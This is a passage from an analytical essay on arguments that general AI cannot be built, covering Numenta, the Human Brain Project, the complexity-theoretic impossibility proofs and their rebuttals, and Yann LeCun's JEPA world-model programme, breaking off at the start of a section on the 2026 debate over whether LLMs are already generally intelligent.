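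Numenta, a small private company, spent about twenty years on this. Its early software could spot unusual events in streams of data, such as the readings from a server. Later it used what it knew about the brain, where only a few cells are active at a time, to make ordinary neural networks run faster. In 2024 it launched the Thousand Brains Project with money from the Gates Foundation, and the project became a separate non-profit organisation in 2025. The project's first system, Monty, learned to recognise 77 household objects and their orientations by moving a simulated sensor over them. It needed far less computation than a standard vision network. This result supports the theory, though the task was narrow. Numenta also still compares LLMs with the brain. One of its researchers, Subutai Ahmad, joined a Microsoft Research podcast that contrasts them with the brain, which learns continuously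 and is connected to senses and muscles.

The Human Brain Project was much larger and had a different purpose. In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his proposal as one of its two flagship science projects, planned to last a decade and cost more than a billion euros. The idea was to combine all available data about neurons in ever larger simulations, which would help explain the brain, treat its diseases and inspire new computers. Markram hoped that a sufficiently detailed copy of the brain would produce a theory of intelligence, rather than starting from one. This puts him nearer to the brain-copiers in Yudkowsky's list than to Hawkins.

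In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter about the Human Brain Project, and hundreds more soon signed it. The immediate cause was a plan to drop research on cognition from the project's core. The signatories thought the project was too narrow, badly run, and at serious risk of failing. Many critics also thought a large simulation was premature, because nobody knew which details of a neuron matter and there was no theory of what the circuits were for. Without such a theory, it is hard to tell whether a simulation that contains all the known facts still leaves out something essential. Mediators largely sided with the critics in 2015, and the project changed its leadership and turned towards tools and data for other researchers.

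Also in 2015, Markram's separate, Swiss-funded Blue Brain Project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat. A human brain has about 86 billion, nearly three million times as many. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. It produced detailed brain atlases, a shared computing service, two experimental computers modelled on neurons, and personalised brain models that doctors have been testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery. The critics were right that it would not simulate a human brain, but its final aims were mostly scientific and medical, and by those standards the results are respectable.

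Comparing these projects with the LLMs of 2026 is not a fair test of whether theory helps. Technology companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on LLMs and the computers to run them, while Numenta has had less than a thousandth of that. The Human Brain Project was not trying to build a general intelligence. The comparison also sets the one approach that succeeded against a few that did not, and leaves out decades of disappointing neural networks.

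Money can't be the whole explanation, though, because most of it came after the results. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network for about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. In the main annual contest, its five guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best rival. Goertzel and Hawkins could both have afforded those graphics cards. By then each had been working on his theory for most of a decade or longer, and neither had a result that led other laboratories to abandon their own work and copy his.

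## Two attempts to prove that general intelligence cannot be built

Two groups of researchers believe they have found a principle that rules out general intelligence even in machines nobody has built yet, which a list of failed projects cannot do. Both largely accept that a computer could run the right program if somebody supplied it, but they deny that anyone could obtain that program, either by writing it or by training a network.

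### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo and Jobst Landgrebe is an AI entrepreneur. Their paper defends a book that they published in 2022 and revised in 2025. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely a person living in a natural and social environment. The parts of such a system depend on one another, exchange energy with their surroundings and change with context, so no set of equations captures the whole.
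2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means that averages over the past can be a bad guide to what any one case will do.
3. Machine learning can generalise only if the data in training and the data in use come from the same fixed distribution.
4. In a non-ergodic world they never do, so no quantity of past data will yield an adequate model of intelligent behaviour.
5. A computer can only carry out mathematical models, so no computer will have general intelligence.

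Faster hardware would not help, because what is missing is the model. Nor do they think that the mind is anything more than matter.

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases:

$$\frac{x_1+x_2+\dots+x_n}{n}\;\to\;\overline{x}\quad\text{as }n\text{ grows}$$

The left side is the average of a quantity x over the first n steps of one run, and the right side is its average over all runs. Rolling a die is ergodic, so one person who rolls it 6,000 times gets about the same average as 6,000 people who roll it once each.

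Landgrebe and Smith take their example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth across many players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins half his rounds loses about 5 per cent a round, because his typical factor is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95. If everybody starts with 100 dollars, then after 100 rounds the average wealth is about 13,000 dollars but the typical player has 52 cents, because a few extremely lucky people hold nearly all the money.

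### A changing world and what can be learned from it

The gamble is clearly non-ergodic, but it is also very easy to learn. Someone who watches a few dozen rounds can work out the two factors and how often each comes up, and then calculate both averages. The two averages even agree for the logarithm of wealth, which falls by an average of 0.053 a round whether you follow one player for a long time or many players for one round. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, because those lack such recurring patterns. They may be right, but then their argument depends on the lack of patterns, for which they need separate evidence.

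Step 4 confuses non-ergodicity with a change of distribution. Suppose a bag contains two coins, one of which lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. You draw one and flip it for ever. Your long-run share of heads will be 0.9 or 0.1, but the average over all possible draws is 0.5, so the process is non-ergodic. A learner that has seen many such draws will still do very well with yours. After three heads in a row, the odds are 729 to 1 that you have the first coin. An LLM does something similar when it uses the opening of a text to infer whether the text is a recipe or a contract.

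Distributions do change in practice, and Landgrebe and Smith are right that this matters. A low average error in training is a reliable guide to future errors only if future cases resemble the training examples.

Even without a guarantee, a learner can succeed by finding a rule that also holds in the new cases. Isaac Newton based his law of gravitation on the planets and moons known in 1687, and in 1846 astronomers used it to find Neptune. To prove that general intelligence cannot be built, one would have to show that machines always miss such rules.

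People also learn from a limited past and have to act in a changed world, so the argument may rule out human learning too. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is what they mean by intelligence. But childhood and a very long evolution have prepared the brain. Their reply also implies that a physical object can respond adequately to such processes, so the argument about distributions can't be enough by itself. They also need the claim that a machine, unlike a brain, would have to run an adequate model of the whole system.

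### Whether a machine needs a model of the whole brain

The most thorough attack on that claim came from the computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) reviewed the first edition of the book, which asserts that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. He distinguishes emulation, in which a program goes through the same steps as a person, from simulation, in which it gets the same results by any method. He argues that AI needs at most a simulation. The simulation doesn't have to match any particular person, because human ability covers a wide range and a machine only has to fall within it.

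All models leave things out, and Rapaport thinks this often makes them useful. Someone flying a hot-air balloon doesn't need to know the position of every atom of gas. The book also holds self-driving cars to the standard of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't meet that standard, and that we should count serious accidents instead.

The book also says that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail, because its results diverge exponentially from reality. That is a problem for forecasting, since a weather model can't predict where a storm will be in two months. But the storms it simulates for that date still behave like storms. Similarly, a machine that talks to people has to reply sensibly, but it doesn't have to give the exact reply a particular person would have given.

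Rapaport's other main complaint is about the word "cannot", which might mean that nobody currently knows how to model a complex system fully, or that no method could exist. Alan Turing proved something of the second kind in 1936, when he showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the stronger sense, but they show no such contradiction. Their evidence is a long survey of existing methods and the opinions of two famous physicists, Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, that the necessary revolution in mathematics won't happen. Rapaport compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough.

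He thought that ChatGPT only appeared to understand, and that AGI would probably have to combine such programs with symbolic AI. He doesn't show that any approach would achieve AGI, so his criticism leaves it as an open research problem.

### Two replies that Landgrebe and Smith reject

Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved it in 1989. A network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as you like, if it has enough units. So if intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network has it. Landgrebe and Smith make three objections:

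- The theorem doesn't tell you whether training will ever find the right connection strengths.
- It covers a fixed, bounded region, and the real world is open-ended.
- It assumes that there is a stable function to approximate.

The point about training is correct and is enough to refute the appeal to the theorem. The point about stability is weaker, because the input can include the history of a situation. A chatbot receives the whole conversation so far, so its answer to the same question can change with the context even though the function stays the same.

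The other reply appeals to a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985: a universal computing machine could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so on this view a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the equations and the starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, a state nobody can measure. This is a good argument against copying a brain particle by particle, but it has little bearing on LLMs, whose developers never tried to do that.

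They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events, and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. This is true, but the person whose brain was simulated had no such model either and was still generally intelligent, so general intelligence does not require one. They also argue that intelligence needs the whole system to be working, because drugs and mental illness impair it. But some patients lose language and keep their mathematical ability, which suggests that parts of intelligence can work without other parts.

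### A concession and a prediction

Much of the 2026 paper is about benchmarks. Landgrebe and Smith review evidence that test questions leak into training data, that companies privately try out many versions of a model and publish the best score, and that AI graders prefer long answers. They also cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. But they say that none of this proves their thesis, because a faulty test can't show whether a machine has an ability or lacks it. They also accept that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to keep their questions out of training data.

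They also predict that machines will fail tests that use non-ergodic data, if testers keep the data out of training and renew it continuously. They think machines won't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and word fragments that an LLM reads.

Taken literally, the prediction is already false. A thousand common words can form 10³⁰ sequences of ten words. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, 10¹⁸ would remain, while developers train large models on tens of trillions of tokens (a few times 10¹³). Nearly every paragraph people type into a chatbot is therefore new to it, and it usually responds adequately. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and Alpöge completed six weeks after the paper's date, was not in any model's training data either.

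Read more charitably, Landgrebe and Smith claim that machines will fail in new kinds of situation where the rules themselves keep changing. The Riemann hypothesis then doesn't count against them, because mathematics has fixed rules. Their chief example is the failures of reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which they say already make their point obvious. But the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles those models failed, also has fixed rules, so the example doesn't support this version of their claim. A better test would put a system into an unfamiliar workplace for some months and compare it with new employees. Landgrebe and Smith would also have to say beforehand what result would change their minds, and they haven't named a score or a date.

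### A theorem about learning to behave like people

The other attempt uses complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claim to prove that building a machine with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. Van Rooij and Guest are cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands. They accept the idea that thinking is a kind of computation, and their proof assumes it.

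The paper imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she has time for, each consisting of a situation and something that a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors. She can use any method of machine learning, including ones that nobody has invented. She must find a program A that fits into her computer's memory and does slightly better than chance:

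$$p\;\ge\;\frac{k}{m}+\epsilon(n)$$

Here p is the probability that A does something a person might do, in a situation drawn at random from the distribution 𝒟 of human behaviour. The machine has m possible behaviours, of which a person might show k, so the fraction is the success rate of random choice. A situation takes n binary digits to describe, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If the machine could do 1,000 things and a person might do any of 10 of them, random choice would succeed 1 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², A has to succeed 1.01 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's method may even fail on most runs, as long as it succeeds often enough.

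van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. For n = 100 that is a million steps. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰, and a computer doing a billion steps a second would need 40 trillion years. The theorem is that no tractable method solves AI-by-Learning, assuming, as most experts believe but nobody has proved, that certain standard problems have no fast solution.

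The proof compares AI-by-Learning with a more artificial problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit. You also receive a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program always gets y from x, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable, under the same kind of assumption. The rest of the proof is by contradiction:

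1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if each x were a situation and each y a behaviour.
3. Run the method several times, test each resulting program on fresh pairs and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr Ingenia has no such method.

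van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys". Such systems may seem human, but they will be wrong in exponentially many situations, and anyone who finds one very human-like hasn't tested it hard enough. They extend this to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception.

### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out that the proof has a gap because the original paper uses the symbol 𝒟 for two different things. In the informal discussion, 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast process could generate. Step 2 needs the second meaning because the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore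 shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists had known in some form since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so the same argument can be applied to other tasks. Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The argument would then show that no machine can learn to label them, but a network built by Krizhevsky and his colleagues learned to do so in 2012. Guerzhoy also suggests the task of judging whether an image is darker or lighter than mid-grey. If the proof worked for human behaviour, it would also show that this is impossible to learn, even though a program only has to average the brightness of the pixels.

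Problems that are hard in general often have easy cases. In the satisfiability problem, you have to make every condition in a list true by choosing "true" or "false" for each variable. No one knows a fast method that works for all lists, but there is one for lists in which each condition mentions only two variables. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) makes a similar argument about mathematics. It argues that because searching for proofs has high complexity, computers we can actually build cannot handle arbitrary instances of that problem. This conclusion is compatible with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians don't choose their problems arbitrarily.

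Van Rooij and her co-authors grant that a program with human-like behaviour exists, which widens the gap in their proof. If the program exists, so does a very fast "learner" that ignores the examples and prints it. Nobody knows how to write this learner, but a problem is tractable if a fast method exists, even if nobody has found it. The theorem can therefore only be about a large family of distributions. To apply it to people, one would have to show that human behaviour varies enough to include the hard members of that family.

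Guerzhoy argues that this would require a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. The network that learned ImageNet, for example, had a structure suited to natural images. There might be a similarly good bias for learning human behaviour. He doesn't claim to have shown that there is one, or that AGI is possible.

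Van Rooij has stressed that the proof doesn't allow arbitrary distributions, only those that a fast process could generate. This is the closest thing to a reply to Guerzhoy, but it doesn't help much, because a fast process can still generate random gibberish or the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples don't help predict the next output. A defender could say that people can compute a hash function with pen and paper, so human behaviour does include unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy answers that if the training data include the intermediate steps, or a program for the function, the learner may not have to work out the function from its outputs alone. In any case, hardly anybody does this, so a machine could fail at all of it and still easily beat chance across human behaviour as a whole.

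Another difficulty is that chatbots are far above chance in written conversation, although Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet the theorem's low standard. A random string of letters is almost never an appropriate reply to a question, while chatbots reply appropriately most of the time. Strictly, the theorem concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no test at one size can contradict it. For the same reason, it doesn't imply that a system will fail at the sizes people deal with.

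Even a repaired proof would be about whether a machine can resemble people, and a machine could imitate people poorly and still be competent at a very wide range of tasks. The paper uses the phrase "human-like or human-level" as if the two went together, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol partly with moves that no expert would have expected from a person.

Guerzhoy (2026) added an argument from evolution in a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If no physical process can feasibly produce users of human-level language, it is hard to explain how the Earth produced some. He concludes that either the standard assumption about hard problems is false or an exponentially unlikely event took place. This goes too far, for a reason he gave in the earlier paper. We can't infer anything about the worst case from success in one case, and the case evolution faced may have been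 manageable. Evolution also didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, since there were none. It does show that, unless we were astronomically lucky, general intelligence can arise without an astronomical search.

### Decoys and the study of minds

van Rooij and colleagues have another purpose, which doesn't depend on the theorem. Most critics say that builders fail because they misunderstand the mind. These authors say that the builders' products are now making other people misunderstand it. Some psychologists treat LLMs as models of human thought, or have proposed using them instead of human participants in experiments. The authors use the name "makeism" for the belief that building a mind would be enough to explain it, and they think this belief has misled their field since the 1950s.

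Their best argument is that an LLM may give the same answers as people but get them differently. Many methods of sorting a list, for example, produce the same result, so you can't tell from the sorted list which one somebody used. Radboud University reports a comparison with tide tables, which don't explain the tides, although people used them to predict high and low water long before anyone knew the cause.

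This warning to psychologists is sound even without the theorem. But it creates a problem for critics who want to show that AI will fail. If several methods can produce the same behaviour, a machine doesn't have to use the human one, which makes the necessity premise harder to defend.

### What a working proof looks like

There are valid proofs that a particular design can't do a particular task. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book of them about Rosenblatt's perceptrons. The best-known example uses a single unit with two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold t. Can it output 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1? It would need

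$$0\le t,\qquad w_1>t,\qquad w_2>t,\qquad w_1+w_2\le t$$

The two middle conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. So no choice of weights will work, however much data or time the builder has.

This proof fully specifies the design and the task, and it concerns that exact task rather than the worst one in a large family. It also shows how narrow such results are, because adding one layer lets the network get the right answer. One unit in the new layer detects "at least one", another detects "both", and the network subtracts the second from the first. A similar proof about LLMs would have to specify how many layers the model has, how much it may write before answering, and whether it can use other programs or go on learning. The proof would apply to a modified system only if that system still met those conditions.

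Such a proof would also need a definition of general intelligence that people satisfy, and true premises about the world the machine has to work in. If it relied on how fast computing time grows, it would have to give actual numbers. Complexity theorists call both 2ⁿ and 2^(n/100) exponential, but at n = 1,000 a method that takes 2ⁿ steps is impractical, while one that takes 2^(n/100) steps needs only 1,024.

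Critics can check for hidden errors by replacing the machine with a child. A child learns to behave like other people from a limited number of examples. If the theorem about Dr Ingenia ruled out learning human behaviour from examples by any feasible method, it would also rule out children learning it that way. The obvious reply is that children are born with a brain suited to the task. But that is an inductive bias, so the critic then has to prove that no builder could give a machine one that is good enough.

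## LeCun's argument that text is not enough

Yann LeCun also compares machines with children, but he thinks that a better-designed neural network could learn what a child learns. He helped to build the technology he criticises, developing the convolutional network in the late 1980s. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, notes that he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In November 2025, after twelve years as chief AI scientist at Meta (formerly Facebook), he left to found the company Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). He told Knees and Holtermann (2026), in *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, that LLMs would "not lead to intelligence on a human level".

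In LeCun's version of the four-step argument, F is a world model learned from the senses. He believes machines can have F and is trying to build one that does.

### A child's eyes and a chatbot's reading

LeCun's best-known argument is a piece of arithmetic. Developers train a large LLM on 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At about three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes of text, which he says would take a person some 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

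$$16{,}000\ \text{hours}\times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds}\times 2\ \text{MB}\approx 115\ \text{terabytes}$$

The rate is a rough guess. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him using 1 megabyte a second, which halves the total. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that at a conference in July 2026 he put the text and the child's input at about 10¹⁴ bytes (100 terabytes) each. He concludes that nobody will reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

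In 2024 LeCun assumed that the eye supplied 20 megabytes a second, compared a child with a smaller LLM, and said that the child had seen 50 times as much data. He has since lowered his estimate for the eye, and developers have enlarged their training sets, so the ratio is now close to one. His conclusion has not changed, which suggests that it never depended much on the ratio.

The arithmetic does correct a common impression, which Chomsky and his co-authors shared, that LLMs need vastly more data than people. A child hears little speech but takes in a great deal of data through sight.

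A count of bytes is not enough to support the conclusion about intelligence, because a byte can carry a lot of useful information or none. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people's actions and choices, from typing to playing video games, express only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes, which is 1.6 million times less than LeCun's figure. People surely learn more from sight than they express in action, so 72 megabytes is too low. The useful amount lies between the two numbers, but nobody knows where.

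Video is also highly redundant, since one moment in a room looks much like the next. LeCun has answered that redundancy is an advantage, because a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of its input needs clues in the visible parts and can learn nothing from random noise. He is right, but this makes bytes an even worse measure of how much can be learned, since sixteen thousand hours of a blank wall would be perfectly predictable and would teach a child almost nothing.

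People born blind develop full intelligence, which is a problem for LeCun's argument because, by his own method of counting, a blind child receives far less data than an LLM. His figure of two megabytes a second amounts to one byte a second for each of about 2 million fibres in the optic nerves. The nerves from the ears have about 60,000 fibres, and those for touch in the skin about 230,000. At the same rate per fibre, a blind child has received about 17 terabytes by the age of four. This leaves out sensors in the muscles and joints, but even twice as much would be far less than an LLM is trained on. The child still knows how to find a cup and drink from it. LeCun can plausibly reply that touch and movement teach what sight teaches, but then his argument depends on the kind of experience rather than the number of bytes.

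He has also underestimated what text contains. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, text-only models were correctly answering that the object moves. Writers seldom state such facts, but they describe many events that make sense only if the facts are true.

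Developers now train leading models on images, sound and video as well as text. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that ways of adding vision to LLMs were hacks, because nobody trained the whole system together or trained it on video. Developers have since done more of both, so his complaint now has to be about how models learn from images.

His own research programme suggests that how a model learns matters more than how much data it gets. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a model based on his ideas, on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times what a four-year-old has seen. The model still understands the world much less well than a four-year-old does.

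### Predicting a description of the scene

LeCun's method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose that a robot has a camera and someone wants it to learn what its movements do:

1. A network called the encoder, E, turns the current camera image oₜ into a list of numbers, E(oₜ), which serves as an abstract description of the scene.
2. A second network, the predictor F, takes that description and the robot's next action aₜ, and predicts the description of the next image.
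3. The encoder then describes the image that actually comes next.
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the difference between the prediction and the actual description:

$$\left\lVert F(E(o_t),a_t)-E(o_{t+1})\right\rVert^2$$

The encoder could make prediction perfect but useless by giving every image the same description. Builders prevent this by adding a penalty that keeps the descriptions varied, or by training the encoder first and then keeping it fixed.

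To use the model, you show the robot a picture of the result you want. It uses its predictor to test many sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted description is closest to the picture's description. It carries out the first action or two, looks again and replans.

LeCun opposes predicting pixels because most of them don't matter and many are unpredictable. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will flutter, and a network that has to produce a single picture will average the possibilities into a blur. Modern video generators avoid the blur by generating one possible future, so the argument from blurring is weaker than it was. A better argument is that planning with pixels is slower. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that a version of V-JEPA 2 needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable method that generated pixels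 needed about 4 minutes.

In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), including LeCun and others at AMI, stacked several of these models so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level makes a rough plan and passes intermediate goals down. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18 per cent of trials with one level and 73 per cent with three. The higher levels retained the robot's location but lost the positions of its legs. LeCun had hoped for this kind of abstraction, and the researchers had not specified which details to drop. A fourth level reduced success to 63 per cent, and in a block-pushing task even a third level worsened results, probably because the training clips were too short.

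Another result in the paper fits LeCun's argument less well. When Zhang and colleagues trained a single-level model on videos of real robots in many different rooms, its encoder learned to describe the room but not the robot, because the room didn't change during a clip and so was easiest to predict. The resulting plans were useless. The researchers fixed this by also training the network to infer which action had come between two successive descriptions. Learning to predict was therefore not enough for the network to capture what mattered, and they had to add another training goal. They tested the improved model only by comparing its plans with recorded human ones, and have not yet used it to control a physical robot.

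### Cars and kitchens

LeCun often says that current AI can pass a bar exam but can't do what a child or teenager does easily. In a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, he pointed out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while no car has yet reached level 5 automation, the ability to drive itself anywhere a person could. He makes a similar point about household robots, which still can't clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher in an unfamiliar home.

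Driverless cars work within limits. By February 2026 the American company Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six urban areas with nobody at the wheel. Its cars are level 4, meaning they drive themselves only in areas and conditions the company has approved. They depend on detailed maps and laser sensors, and had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. This supports LeCun's claim that machines learn to drive far less efficiently than teenagers, but it doesn't show that machines can't learn. The comparison also leaves out the 17 years a teenager has spent watching things move. LeCun would agree, since he thinks those years supply the world model.

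Robots that handle objects are further behind. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained JEPA models at Meta on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. That is almost as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and the encoder had already learned from much more. The researchers then tested the largest model on a real robot arm, along with two Physical Intelligence models that combine language, vision and action. Those two models start from a network trained on text and images from the Web, so they are closer to the approach LeCun rejects.

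| Task | RoboJEPA, largest model | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67% | 22% | 5% |
| Lift an object | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Pick up an object and put it elsewhere | 27% | 40% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a contest, because RoboJEPA received a photograph of the finished task while the other models received written instructions. But π0.5's scores are odd, because a robot can't pick something up and put it elsewhere without grasping it. The researchers suspect that words such as "lift" were rare in its training data. If so, its failure resembles that of the networks that learned "walk twice" and "jump" but couldn't "jump twice". This gives some support to LeCun's view that a machine should learn about objects first and attach words to them later.

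JEPA models also improve predictably as they get bigger. The researchers fitted a formula to models with up to 2 billion connection strengths, and it predicted the prediction errors of models with 4 and 8 billion well. In simulation, only the models with the most training could push an object towards a target. However, based on the same formula, the error already seems close to the lowest level possible with the current data and training method. The largest model also needs several seconds to plan a few steps, which would make it slow at a job such as waiting tables.

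Other recent results are no more impressive. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports that π0.5 scored 20.5 per cent on MolmoSpaces, a public benchmark for robots, and that a compressed version made by another company scored 30.8 per cent. Companies may have better unpublished models, but these scores fit LeCun's claim that physical skill lags far behind skill with symbols. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same observation in 1988, long before LLMs, and robots of every design, including LeCun's, have this problem, so it can't be evidence against LLMs in particular.

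In July 2026 LeCun called the "G" in AGI nonsense. He has long argued that human intelligence is itself specialised, and he prefers to speak of human-level AI. By that standard a machine must cope with kitchens and roads as well as documents, and current ones fall short. His evidence is much less relevant to a standard based on office work. He grants that LLMs are good with symbols, so their help in solving open mathematical problems doesn't refute him directly. Those results are harder to reconcile with his view that LLMs can't reason or plan. Other researchers reply that LLMs already contain world models learned from text.

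### What AMI Labs has shown

Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun wants AMI to build systems that understand the physical world, keep lasting memories, reason, and plan long series of actions. AMI raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That is a lot of money for a new company, though far less than the leading LLM developers have. AMI's investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office.

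The public results so far are research papers. The clearest is H-JEPA, which builds on LeWorldModel, a small model that LeCun developed with university researchers. Cuth (2026) reports in *Inside LeWorldModel* that LeWorldModel has 15 million connection strengths, trains on a single graphics processor and plans 48 times faster than its closest large rival. Cadot (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* that, in an October 2026 study by LeCun and Randall Balestriero, a small model formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. This is evidence about efficiency, but a better internal picture is useful only if the model can do something with it.

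AMI has not released a product. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, says that AMI and similar companies disclose little about their progress. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company has nothing to show or is keeping its results secret.

### Results that would settle it

LeCun makes two main claims, that LLMs are a dead end and that JEPA is a better route. The same result can support one and count against the other. Suppose that a robot learns to clear up unfamiliar kitchens after about as much practice as a teenager needs:

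| What the first such robot runs on | "LLMs are a dead end" | "JEPA is a better route" |
|---|---|---|
| A JEPA model trained on video and action | For | For |
| A model that generates video | For | Against |
| An LLM with vision, further trained on robot data | Against | Against |

The middle row is a real possibility. In November 2026 the American company Runway released Praxis-1, which predicts video and actions together, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026). Developers can download and adapt it. It learns mostly from video, filmed from the outside, of people or other machines at work, and much less from demonstrations in which a person steers the robot. If it succeeds, LeCun could fairly say that it shows the value of learning by watching, but it will have succeeded by predicting the images he advises builders to ignore.

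The dispute would be harder to judge if a mix of the two approaches succeeded. *Semantic Tube Prediction*, by Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, adds a JEPA-style objective to the training of an ordinary language model so that it learns from less data. If developers adopt this widely, LeCun will have improved the design he calls a dead end, and both sides will be able to cite the result as support.

LeCun has said that world models may take about a decade to mature, as Fortune (2025) reported. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gives March 2028 as its median forecast for AMI's first public release, and a 21 per cent chance that a world model will beat the best LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028. If AMI has nothing to sell in 2027, that will hardly count against LeCun, because he never promised a product by then. Researchers could run a more useful test much sooner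 by giving JEPA models and LLM-based robots the same new chore, with the same arm and the same instructions, and counting the hours of practice each needs. LeCun would lose his best argument for JEPA models if they did not need clearly fewer hours.

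## The 2026 dispute over whether general intelligence has arrived

LeCun's argument is about what LLMs will never do. In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that LLMs had already done enough to count as generally intelligent, and called the evidence clear (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, Leon Bergen is a linguist, and David Danks works on data science and philosophy. If they are right, the objection fails for LLMs whichever F a critic prefers, because either LLMs have F or general intelligence doesn't need it.

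### The case for yes

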